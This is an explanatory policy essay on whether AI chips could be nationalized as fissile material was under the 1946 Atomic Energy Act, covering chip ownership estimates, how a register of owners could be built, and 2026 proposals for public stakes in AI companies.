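# Why a civilian market and an installed base make AI chips harder to nationalize than fissile material

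## The 1946 takeover of fissionable material

Nationalization is the transfer of property from private to state ownership by law. Governments have mostly nationalized railways, mines, banks and utilities, and they have usually paid the former owners, though often less than the owners wanted. Expropriation is a broader legal term for any taking of private property by a state, with or without adequate payment. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use.

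In 1946, US law used the term "fissionable material" for plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235, and similar substances that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Since 1954, US law has called these substances "special nuclear material," and most people now say "fissile material." Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share.

AI chips are processors built or used for the large parallel calculations of artificial intelligence. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first made for computer graphics. Others, such as Google's TPU, are designed specifically for AI. Some GPU models go into data centres and others into home computers. The installed base is the chips already sold and still in use, as distinct from annual production.

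In 1946 the United States nationalized all fissionable material within its jurisdiction. Writers on AI policy have since compared AI chips to enriched uranium, so the 1946 law is an obvious place to look for a model if a government wanted to own the chips. The law itself is quite adaptable. Most of the difficulty in applying it to chips comes from the unusual circumstances in which Congress passed it.

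### What Congress enacted

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian board, and made it the owner of fissionable material. President Truman approved the Act on 1 August 1946. Section 5(a) contains the ownership rules, and a law nationalizing chips would need a counterpart to each clause.

The definition of fissionable material covered plutonium, uranium enriched in uranium-235 to any level, and any other material that the Commission determined to be capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. The Commission could therefore widen the class without going back to Congress.

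The Act itself made all right, title and interest in fissionable material within or under US jurisdiction, "now or hereafter produced", the property of the Commission. This required no prior purchase contract or court order, and it applied to new material as soon as it was produced.

Congress promised just compensation to three groups of people:

- anyone who owned an interest in fissionable material when the Act became law;
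- anyone who owned a material that the Commission later added to the definition;
- anyone who lawfully produced some in the course of privately financed research.

The Commission could let someone keep possession of fissionable material, but only the Commission could now own it. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became unlawful to possess or transfer the material without the Commission's authorization.

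The distribution clause let the Commission supply fissionable material to others, free or for a charge, for research, medical therapy, or a use it had licensed. No applicant could receive enough to build a bomb. Within that limit, Congress directed the Commission to supply enough for "widespread independent research". The Commission also had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used the material in a way their application had not disclosed.

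The 1946 Act's separation of title from possession is the part that would apply best to AI chips. A government could, on paper, take title to every GPU in a university's machine room and leave the machines running in place, under conditions and subject to recall. Congress also included a duty to pay private owners, so the Act's legal form does not depend on the government already holding the goods. The 1946 takeover does not show how well that form would work with thousands or millions of owners, because there seems to have been nobody to pay.

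### Who held the material

Private firms never had time to build up a stock of fissionable material. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the US government had formed a committee to coordinate fission research by October 1939, and the Army took over responsibility for the large-scale work in June 1942. Everything that could make fissionable material in quantity came out of this Army program, the Manhattan Project, and the government paid for it.

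According to a history of the US plutonium stock by the Department of Energy, the Commission's eventual successor, the government owned all special nuclear material from the 1940s to 1954. "With minor exceptions", the Commission, contractors running government plants, or the Defense Department held the material. The exceptions concern only who had custody.

Two Department of Energy documents allow a rough estimate of how much fissionable material existed when Truman approved the Act. *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001) gives production by fiscal year, and fiscal 1946 ended on 30 June, a month before the approval. It counts only uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, so it omits less enriched material that the Act also covered. *Plutonium Acquisitions* shows three production reactors operating in that period, all at Hanford in Washington State, which started up between September 1944 and February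 1945 and had a design power of 250 megawatts each. Reactors of this type make roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so the three would have made about 450 kilograms by the end of July 1946 if they had run continuously at full design power. Real output was lower because reactors have to be shut down at times.

| Source | Output to mid-1946 |
|---|---|
| Magnetic separation plant (Y-12), Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 915 kg of uranium, containing 695 kg of uranium-235 |
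| Gaseous diffusion plant (K-25), Oak Ridge | 4,418 kg of uranium, containing 1,233 kg of uranium-235 |
| Three reactors, Hanford | At most about 450 kg of plutonium |

The two uranium rows overlap, so adding them counts some material twice. The diffusion plant's product averaged only about 28 percent uranium-235, and Oak Ridge used enriched uranium from that plant as feed for the magnetic plant, Y-12. The first row is the better guide to finished bomb material, though it slightly overstates the stock because some of Y-12's output had gone into the Hiroshima bomb. These inaccuracies do not affect the conclusion, because even with the double counting the total is less than six tonnes, at a handful of guarded sites.

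The handover was correspondingly simple, since in substance one part of the government gave the material to another. Section 9 of the Act directed the President to transfer to the Commission all fissionable material owned by any government agency, along with the weapons, plants, patents and contracts. Truman did so by Executive Order 9816, which took effect at midnight on 31 December 1946 and required each agency to supply an inventory of what it was giving up. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947) describes the preparations, which took most of December. The commissioners had toured the main sites in November. The Manhattan District then had more than 5,000 direct employees, and its contractors had more than 50,000 at the installations they ran. Major problems included keeping money flowing on the day of the change, FBI security investigations, and deciding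 which military functions should stay with the Army. The commissioners reported no dispute with an owner.

Even this single holder did not know exactly what it had. The Department of Energy notes that measurement accuracy limited the early controls, and that significant uncertainty remained even after methods improved. The Commission also found the Manhattan District's financial records inadequate for peacetime. These bookkeeping problems were inside one organization, where they are much easier to handle than across a market.

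The first samples of plutonium are the one possible example of private, or at least non-federal, material. Seaborg recalls in *The Plutonium Story* that plutonium was first synthesized and identified at the University of California, Berkeley, in late 1940 and early 1941, using the university's cyclotrons. The Berkeley laboratory was also the only major site on the Commission's 1947 list that the government did not own, apart from certain buildings and equipment. It is unclear whether anyone at the university thought of those samples as property that the Act had taken, but the quantities were too minute to matter much to the scale of the takeover.

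These accounts contain no record of compensation for fissionable material. The Commission's first report does not mention any, though that is weak evidence, since the Commission had been in charge for only four weeks. The later material balances are stronger evidence. The Department of Energy's uranium history sorts every acquisition from 1945 to 1996 into enrichment, blending, and receipts from foreign countries, which leaves no category for a purchase from an American owner in 1946. The plutonium history does have a category for American civilian industry, which accounts for 1.7 tonnes out of a total of 111.4. About 0.9 tonnes came from power companies under a programme that Congress created in 1954, for which the government paid $10.4 million. The rest was mostly plutonium in spent reactor fuel, along with scrap and other material, much of it government plutonium coming back. A small payment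 in the 1940s could be missing from both histories, but a large one could not.

The private property Congress did have to deal with was patents. Section 11 of the Act revoked patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and promised just compensation for them. In its first report, the Commission said it expected to appoint a Patent Compensation Board, but it had no similar plan for owners of plutonium.

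### A material without customers

Fissionable material had no civilian market in 1946, and Congress made sure that none would appear without its knowledge. Section 7 of the Act prohibited anyone from using fissionable material or atomic energy, or making equipment that used either, without a licence from the Commission. Research and medical therapy were exempt. For everything else, the Commission first had to conclude that an industrial or commercial use had become practical, then write a report on that use, including its social, economic and international effects. The President had to send the report to Congress with his recommendations, and the Commission could issue the first licence only after Congress had been in session for another ninety days.

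This was a limited burden because nobody had a practical use to license. The Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) called power production a major but long-term goal and said that any estimate of when it would be commercially feasible was "speculative". Several basic advances in physics, chemistry and metallurgy had to come first. Congress opened the field to civilian use in 1954 and allowed private ownership again in 1964.

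There was some civilian demand for related materials. By mid-1947 the Commission was sending out more than 100 shipments a month of radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements that hospitals and laboratories used in research and treatment. But the Act classed these separately, as byproduct materials, which the Commission could distribute but did not have to take from anyone. Researchers who wanted fissionable material itself had to apply to the government, which had made it.

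So the Commission never had to work out the market price of a kilogram of plutonium, or which businesses would stop if it recalled one. AI chips today, by contrast, have purchase prices and hourly rental rates, and many people who rely on them have never owned one.

### How the same law treated uranium ore

The most useful comparison for AI chips may be Section 5(b) of the Act, which deals with source material, meaning uranium and thorium before enrichment or conversion. Unlike plutonium, these had a commercial past. Glassmakers and potters had used uranium compounds as colouring for decades, and companies had mined uranium ore for the radium in it. Mines, stocks and trade were in private hands, subject to wartime controls.

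Congress regulated source material rather than nationalizing it as a class. It required a licence to transfer, receive or export the material once it had left the ground, but exempted quantities the Commission considered unimportant. The Commission could demand reports on ownership, possession and shipment, unless this would discourage independent prospecting for new deposits. It could offer guaranteed prices, and it could buy, requisition or condemn the supplies it needed, with just compensation. Congress also reserved uranium and thorium in public lands for the United States, subject to existing claims.

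The licensing system was running within months. The Commission issued its regulation on 17 March 1947 and put it into effect two weeks later, with reporting rules meant to yield a complete record of stores and shipments. Staff consulted representatives of almost every affected group while drafting it, and the Commission reported that their acceptance was "prompt and wholehearted". The Commission was judging its own regulation, so that account may be too favorable, but the speed with which the regulation took effect suggests that it did not meet much resistance.

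The Act is consistent with the view that Congress nationalized material that had no private owners and licensed material that did, but it doesn't prove it, because there were other reasons to treat the two differently. Source material is further from a bomb, since it must still go through a reactor or an enrichment plant, and the government already owned those. The government also needed private prospectors to keep looking for uranium, and the clause on reporting shows that the drafters had this in mind. All of these reasons probably counted. The last two also have some force for AI chips, because a government that took every chip would still want somebody to design and build the next ones.

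### Chips as uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, write that the main goal of what they call compute security is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that both are physical and hard to make, and that the amount of computing largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a weapon. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips can be counted, tracked and stopped at a border.

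Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, propose licensing rather than government ownership. Sellers of high-end chips would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or relocation. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the chips to enriched uranium, but the regime they describe is close to the one Congress applied in 1946 to source material. They also see one way in which chips could be easier to control than uranium. Since chips are designed products, "not inert raw substances", manufacturers could add firmware that makes a chip report its location or shut down after tampering.

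*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats the analogy in more detail and more carefully. It compares the chain from ore to yellowcake (a uranium concentrate) to enriched uranium with the chain from raw materials to chips to a trained AI model. Both chains are long and expensive, and a government could monitor both. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their production have a single supplier worldwide, while each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

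The same authors list where the comparison breaks down:

- It is possible to infer a fairly narrow set of uses for enriched uranium, while a capable AI model has many more.
- Chips are not radioactive, so the detectors that help to find nuclear material at ports are no use.
- Once someone releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone with moderate skill can run it without the computing that went into training. Nuclear weapons have no real equivalent, because design information without the material has often not been enough to build one.
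- The chip is the place where the processing happens. The thing that goes through the process is data.

That last point affects which part of the 1946 Act is the precedent. Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge, one of the machines that enrich uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the chip to the uranium itself. If the chip is a machine, the relevant rule is section 4, which made the Commission the exclusive owner of all plants that could produce fissionable material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. A chip law on that pattern would take the large data centres and leave small machines alone. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend exempting small-scale AI computing from regulation entirely. Such an exemption would spare a great many owners, but the law would still cover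 the largest and most valuable part of the stock.

The analogy is decent evidence that a government could control chips by tracking where they go. It is much weaker evidence that a government could take ownership of them, since the controls Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind leave title with the buyer. It also doesn't make the circumstances of 1946 any more like those of today.

### The five conditions of 1946

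Five conditions made it easy for Congress to nationalize fissionable material. They do not all matter equally, and a government could perhaps manage without some of them.

1. There was one holder. The Manhattan District and its contractors had practically the entire stock, and the Commission could ask government offices for an inventory. AI chips belong to cloud companies, AI developers, universities, gamers and foreign buyers.
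2. There was no market price. With no trade in plutonium, a private owner would have had no going rate to claim. Owners of chips have invoices.
3. There were no dependent users. Some laboratories wanted fissionable material, but no hospital, bank or factory ran on it. A great many organizations run their daily work on AI chips that they rent from someone else.
4. There was no private stock abroad. The foreign programmes that existed in 1946 were government programmes, and American companies had no plutonium of their own in other countries. American companies do have data centres there.
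5. There was no private production. The government owned the reactors and the separation plants, and section 4 prohibited private ones except for small-scale research. Private companies design and make AI chips, and much of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan, outside the reach of an American ownership law.

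## Counting AI chips and identifying their owners

Nobody has an inventory of AI chips like those Truman required from government agencies in 1946. Most makers don't publish how many they sell, and buyers seldom disclose how many they own, so a government that wanted to take ownership of the chips would have to start from outsiders' estimates.

The most detailed public counts of AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power available for AI. It estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of data-centre chips by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak 8-bit calculating speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. About 16 million H100e were probably running at that point, if a chip takes around three months to go into operation after sale.

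### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the total, and Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not its unit sales. Epoch AI therefore works backwards from the money:

1. Take Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products, which leaves out networking equipment, and subtract a few percent for software and cloud services.
2. Divide the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia told investors about each quarter.
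3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which comes from press reports and analysts.
4. Multiply the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100.

A rough calculation for one year shows how this works. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing products. About 80 percent of that came from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and its successor, the H200. Subtracting about 3 percent for software leaves $79 billion, or 2.8 million chips at roughly $28,000 each. Epoch AI's full model, which works quarter by quarter, gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

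The method can also be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15 percent too low, but its Hopper figure is too high, so the combined total is within 3 percent of Huang's, which is good agreement for an estimate based on press reports of prices.

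Chip counts for the other makers are harder to estimate. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's statements about revenue and a model of what a TPU costs to make. For Huawei, it relies on analysts. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. Across all makers, most of its 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two.

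Epoch AI has made large corrections to its estimates. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36 percent after experts commented on its assumptions. In March it cut its estimate for one Amazon chip, Trainium2, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million because it had started using a figure that Amazon had disclosed. Trainium2 has one designer and one known owner, so a government with the power to demand records could have settled the question by requesting Amazon's records.

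H100e is useful for comparing owners, but an inventory would need to count physical chips, because those are what a government would have to find. One Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100e, while an H20, which Nvidia slowed down to sell in China under US export rules, equals about 0.15. In the first quarter of 2024, Google received about 416,000 units of one small TPU model, equal to only 83,000 H100e. Huang's 7 million chips, about 4 million TPUs from 2024 and 2025, and 1.4 million Trainium2s add up to more than 12 million physical chips. That total omits chips from AMD and Huawei, Nvidia's models for China, and everything older.

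Epoch AI's figure of 20 million excludes gaming cards, the chips in self-driving cars, chips from smaller makers, and Nvidia chips sold before 2022. It also includes chips that owners have since scrapped, though sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the stock.

### The stock in late 2026

Epoch AI's ownership figures run to the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a lot since then. Nvidia's revenue allows a rough update. In the nine months to 25 October 2026, its revenue was $293.6 billion. About 93 percent of revenue in the two most recent quarters came from data centres, and computing products have made up 80 to 85 percent of data-centre revenue in recent years. If both proportions held throughout the nine months, Nvidia sold about $220 billion of computing products. At $43,000 a chip, the middle of the price range that Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's best 2025 model, that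 is about 5 million chips, or 13 million H100e.

If the other makers kept their share of the market, the world's stock at the end of October 2026 was around 40 million H100e, twice what it was ten months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of growth since 2022, about 3.3 times a year, would put it nearer 55 million. Both figures could be far off, since the first assumes 2025 prices and the second assumes that unusually fast growth continued. But a government using the end-of-2025 figure would probably miss about half of the chips.

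### The largest owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These are the five American hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres.

Google is the largest single owner, with about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Its own TPUs make up almost 4 million of that. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia. The estimate leaves out the chips Microsoft and Meta have designed because there are far fewer of them.

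The hyperscalers' combined share is better documented than their individual shares. Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It has not given a figure for each customer, so Epoch AI combines estimates by Bloomberg analysts and the research firm Omdia, then checks them against what the companies report spending on buildings and equipment. For 2025, this gives Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta 13, Amazon and Google 9 each, and Oracle 7 or 8. These shares could be off by several points, but that matters less to a government than to an investor, because a government would demand records from all five companies anyway.

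Two other companies are large enough for separate estimates. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, owned about 520,000 of them at the end of 2025, or 850,000 H100e. xAI, an AI developer that has since merged with SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100e in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. Including these two, seven companies held about 78 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on this list because they own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Anthropic may soon become a sizeable owner, since it ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026.

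Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. Epoch AI treats them as a single group and has not estimated how many there are. The 5 percent excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. The estimate for smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 ranges from 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e, while official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 total only about 400,000 H100e. So it is plausible that Chinese buyers got more Nvidia computing power through smugglers than through official sales.

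### Who holds the rest

The remainder is about 17 percent, or 3.4 million H100e. Epoch AI calls it "Other" and calculates it by subtraction, so any error in the estimates for large owners carries over into it. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated "Other" by about a million H100e. The smuggled chips also come out of this remainder.

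Most of "Other" may belong to "neoclouds", smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. There are at least dozens, including Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 had less than 850,000 H100e in total, around 4 percent of the world's supply. For neoclouds to hold most of "Other", there must be either many more of them or some large ones in Asia and the Middle East. Alternatively, ordinary companies may own more than Epoch AI supposes.

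Nvidia uses the label "sovereign AI" for projects meant to strengthen the AI capabilities of a country other than the United States, and these brought in 15 percent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia said the customers were mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Despite the label, corporations, many of them neoclouds, usually own the chips, rather than governments.

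Much less is known about companies outside the computing business. An exception is Tesla, which told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, about 0.6 percent of the world's total.

The only sign of government laboratories in the sales figures is AMD's MI300A, a chip mainly for scientific computing whose users include US national laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold about 57,500 MI300As in the first nine months of 2024, or nearly the same number of H100e. Even if public laboratories had bought every one, these chips would make up about 0.3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. The laboratories also own other chips, so this figure doesn't cover all their holdings.

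Epoch AI has no separate estimate for universities, but a thousand universities with 500 H100e each would own only 2.5 percent of the total capacity. A government nationalizing the chips would have to notify, inspect and pay each university separately.

### Whether ownership is spreading

The hyperscalers' share of the stock rose through 2024 and 2025, but Nvidia's recent sales suggest that the rise may have stopped. In May 2026 Nvidia (2026) began to divide its data-centre revenue into "Hyperscale" and "ACIE", which covers AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises.

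secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator, gives the split for the quarter that ended in October 2026. The two figures add up to the $107.6 billion total in Nvidia's press release. S&P Global (2026) gives the split for the previous quarter. Both sources also report year-over-year growth for at least one category, so readers can calculate the 2025 figures.

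| Quarter ended | Hyperscale | AI clouds, industry and enterprise | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.1 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

Sales to buyers other than the hyperscalers nearly tripled between October 2025 and October 2026, while sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70 percent. Ownership did spread, but this comparison exaggerates how much, because October 2025 was an unusually strong quarter for the hyperscalers. Their share has fallen by only three or four percentage points since July 2025, and in the latest quarter their purchases grew slightly faster than everybody else's.

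The effect on the whole stock is probably small so far. The hyperscalers owned around 60 percent of all Nvidia computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a 56 percent share of new sales lowers their share of the total only slowly. Google and Amazon also add their own chips, which Nvidia's figures don't include. Some of these chips may eventually go to others, since Anthropic's orders could amount to 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026.

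The number of owners a government would need to register depends on who the new buyers are. CoreWeave and Nebius were among the first companies to run Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, according to *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a press release reprinted by TechPowerUp. A register would need dozens of extra entries if most of the growth is at companies like these, but it could need thousands if most is at factories, banks and hospitals that buy a few servers each. Nvidia's category combines both kinds of buyer, so its figures don't show where most of the growth is.

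### How to build a register

A register would list each chip or server with its location, legal owner and anyone else with a claim on it. The government could assemble one from four kinds of records, but each is incomplete.

Makers' sales records are the natural place to start, because there are so few makers. But Nvidia often sells its chips to companies that assemble servers, such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro, rather than to the companies that will use them. A 2023 article estimated that complete servers packaged by Nvidia brought in only about 20 percent of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia estimates who the final customers are from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. About a fifth of its revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, but Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of the data-centre part of this came from end customers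 in the United States and Europe.

The makers also record sales before the chips reach their final owners. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to the assembler, and the server may reach its owner weeks or months later. At the end of 2025 Nvidia had another $21 billion of inventory that no customer owned yet.

Server assemblers can fill much of this gap, since they know which chips went into which server and who ordered it. But their records are unreliable if the people who keep them are dishonest. In 2026 the US Department of Justice accused several Supermicro employees of shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, faces a similar allegation, and its data centres reportedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered. Even an honest assembler usually knows only the first buyer. If that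 buyer resells a server, or goes bankrupt and its creditors sell the equipment, the assembler may not find out.

Cloud operators know what is in their own buildings, and inspectors could check their claims against electricity use, because a large number of hidden chips would draw power that the operator would have to explain. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per GPU including the rest of the server. For 2025 it published only its power capacity, from which Epoch AI inferred that it was running about 497,000 GPUs. Epoch AI then checked that estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. At typical rental prices, the fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and the company reported $5.1 billion.

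An operator's inventory may not show who legally owns the chips. At Stargate Abilene, a large data centre in Texas, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips, the developers Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power. xAI owns its larger Memphis data centre jointly with outside investors, and Meta plans a joint venture for its Hyperion data centre. Other owners have pledged their chips as collateral for loans. Microsoft rents some computing power from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers. Two companies could therefore report the same chips in good faith.

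Epoch AI avoids the problem by assigning ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", so the 71 percent figure describes which companies control the chips. That is fine for studying the industry, but a government that had to pay for the chips would need to know who was entitled to the money.

Of the four sources, only compulsory reports from owners could cover title, loans and resale together. A chip law could require these reports above some minimum size, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did for uranium ore. It could also require both the seller and the buyer to report every later transfer, so that officials could compare the two reports. Owners would have a reason to comply if the government paid only for registered chips. Big companies could comply easily because they already list their equipment for accounting and tax.

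Compulsory reporting would work worst for owners who have something to hide and owners who have never heard of the rule. Holders of smuggled chips are the clearest example of the first group, and few of them are within reach of an American reporting law. A laboratory or start-up with a couple of second-hand servers might not realize that it had to report them. A minimum size for reporting would exempt most of these small owners, but it would also leave their chips off the register.

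A complete register of seven companies' chips would account for nearly four-fifths of the capacity in the table below. Officials could deal with these few large owners one by one, so the task is more like that of 1946 than one would expect from the total number of chips. The lower rows are harder because they cover far more owners with much less capacity. The shares of the hyperscalers and of official Chinese buyers are Epoch AI's, and the share of CoreWeave and xAI is derived from its estimates. The last three shares are rough guesses and overlap, but together they should come to about 17 percent. The table excludes gaming cards, which have millions of owners.

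| Owner class | Approximate number of owners | Share of capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 5 | 71% |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 2 | 7% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | Unknown | Just over 5% |
| Chinese buyers of smuggled chips | Unknown | 1.5% to 8% |
| Smaller clouds | Dozens at least | Perhaps 5% to 10% |
| Other companies, universities and government laboratories | Probably thousands | Perhaps 2% to 7% |

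## Deciding what to take: chips, companies or rights of use

Even with a complete register, a government would have to decide what to take. It could take title to every capable chip, or only to the chips of the largest owners. It could take shares in the companies that own the chips and leave the chips where they are. Or it could claim a right to use the chips, for a limited time or ahead of other customers.

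In 1946 Congress did not have to choose between taking material, companies or rights of use, because the Manhattan District already held the fissile material, the plants and the programme. The President could transfer all three to the Atomic Energy Commission together. Taking shares in the contractors would have added nothing, because they were running government plants to make government material.

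Companies own most of the leading AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, at $7 billion. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems, cost about $600 million each. The owner of an AI chip is often not its main user, so taking the chip, the company or the right to use the chip would affect different people.

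### The four targets

The capacity shares in this table come from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. They are upper limits because they include chips that American companies keep in other countries.

| Target | Owners to deal with | Share of world capacity | What else the state would get | What would stay private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every capable chip | Probably thousands, or millions if gaming cards count | Around 90%, leaving out Chinese owners | Machines in thousands of separate places | AI models, software and staff |
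| Chips of the five largest owners | Five | 71% | The work of their cloud customers | All other chips, plus models, software and staff |
| Shares in those five companies | Five companies with millions of shareholders | 71%, indirectly | Part of every other business they run, and of their debts | The remaining shares |
| A right of use | Five, or as many operators as the order names | As much as the order claims | Nothing beyond computing time | Title to the chips, and the rest of their time |

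Taking every capable chip comes closest to what Congress did in 1946. No private owner would keep a large amount of computing power, and customers could not avoid the law by moving to an exempt company. But the law would need a definition of "capable". In 1946 the definition could rely on physics, since a material either sustains a chain reaction or doesn't, but chips have no such boundary. If a law exempted Nvidia's slowed-down H20, about seven H20s could, on paper, replace one H100. If it covered the H20 and everything slower, it would add many owners but little capacity.

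Taking chips only from the largest owners avoids most of this problem, because the law could list companies instead of chips, but it is harder to say what the state would get. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the hyperscalers use their chips for three main purposes: renting them to cloud customers, training and running their own AI models, and improving products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI can't tell which of the three is biggest. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud division, and outside estimates for Meta in mid-2025 gave about half to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. A government that took these chips would therefore own some of the hardware that runs the companies' advertising businesses.

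Shares are easier to transfer than chips, since a company can issue or reassign them without touching a data centre. The chips keep working and the company still owns them, so its contracts with lenders and customers can continue. The state would get votes and a claim on profits, but also a stake in the company's other businesses, such as Amazon's retail business or Microsoft's office software.

A right of use would reverse the 1946 arrangement, leaving the owner with title and giving the state the computing time. This would probably be the best fit for a government that needs a lot of computing for a limited purpose, such as a military emergency, and existing law on priority orders offers a partial model. But the owner could do anything with the remaining time, and the state would get no right to the AI models. That second limit could matter a lot. When the US Department of War and Anthropic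 clashed over military use of AI in early 2026, a right to use Amazon's chips would not have given the Department a right to Anthropic's models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats that dispute as the moment when nationalization became a public question.

### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

In 2026, politicians in the United States have argued about taking shares in companies and hardly at all about taking chips. The government had already converted grants for chip factories into 9.9 percent of Intel in August 2025, at $20.47 a share, as Tom's Hardware reports. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the government held stakes of some kind in roughly 20 private companies by June 2026. Some of these are "golden shares", which carry special powers such as a veto.

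Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, made the most far-reaching proposal. He set it out in the *New York Times* on 1 June 2026 and introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* gives these terms:

- The Act covers companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics.
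- Each company pays a one-time tax of 50 percent of its equity, in shares, 90 days after the Act becomes law. Companies that reach the threshold later pay then.
- Companies with other lines of business have to separate them from the AI business, also within 90 days.
- A commission of seven, whom the President nominates from a list that Congress supplies, votes the shares.
- The fund pays out 5 percent of its value every year for direct payments and public services.

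Sanders argues that AI was built on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that the public should be able to slow it down. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, estimates that the first payment could exceed $1,000 a person. It also argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is true in that the government would pay nothing for the shares, but the annual payments would shrink if the shares lost value. Companies without profits rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money, and each sale would reduce its voting power.

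The bill would reach well beyond the developers of AI models. A fund of $7 trillion implies companies worth about $14 trillion, more than sixteen times OpenAI's valuation, so Sanders must be counting the hyperscalers and probably chip makers too. Smaller clouds would also qualify. CoreWeave took in $5.1 billion in 2025 from a fleet that averaged perhaps 375,000 GPUs, and at that rate about 15,000 GPUs would reach the revenue threshold. A university, or a bank that runs AI only for itself, would be exempt because it has no such revenue.

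For an engineer, separation is the weakest part of the plan. Google would have 90 days to decide which company gets the TPUs that serve cloud customers, Google DeepMind and the advertising system. In June, Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

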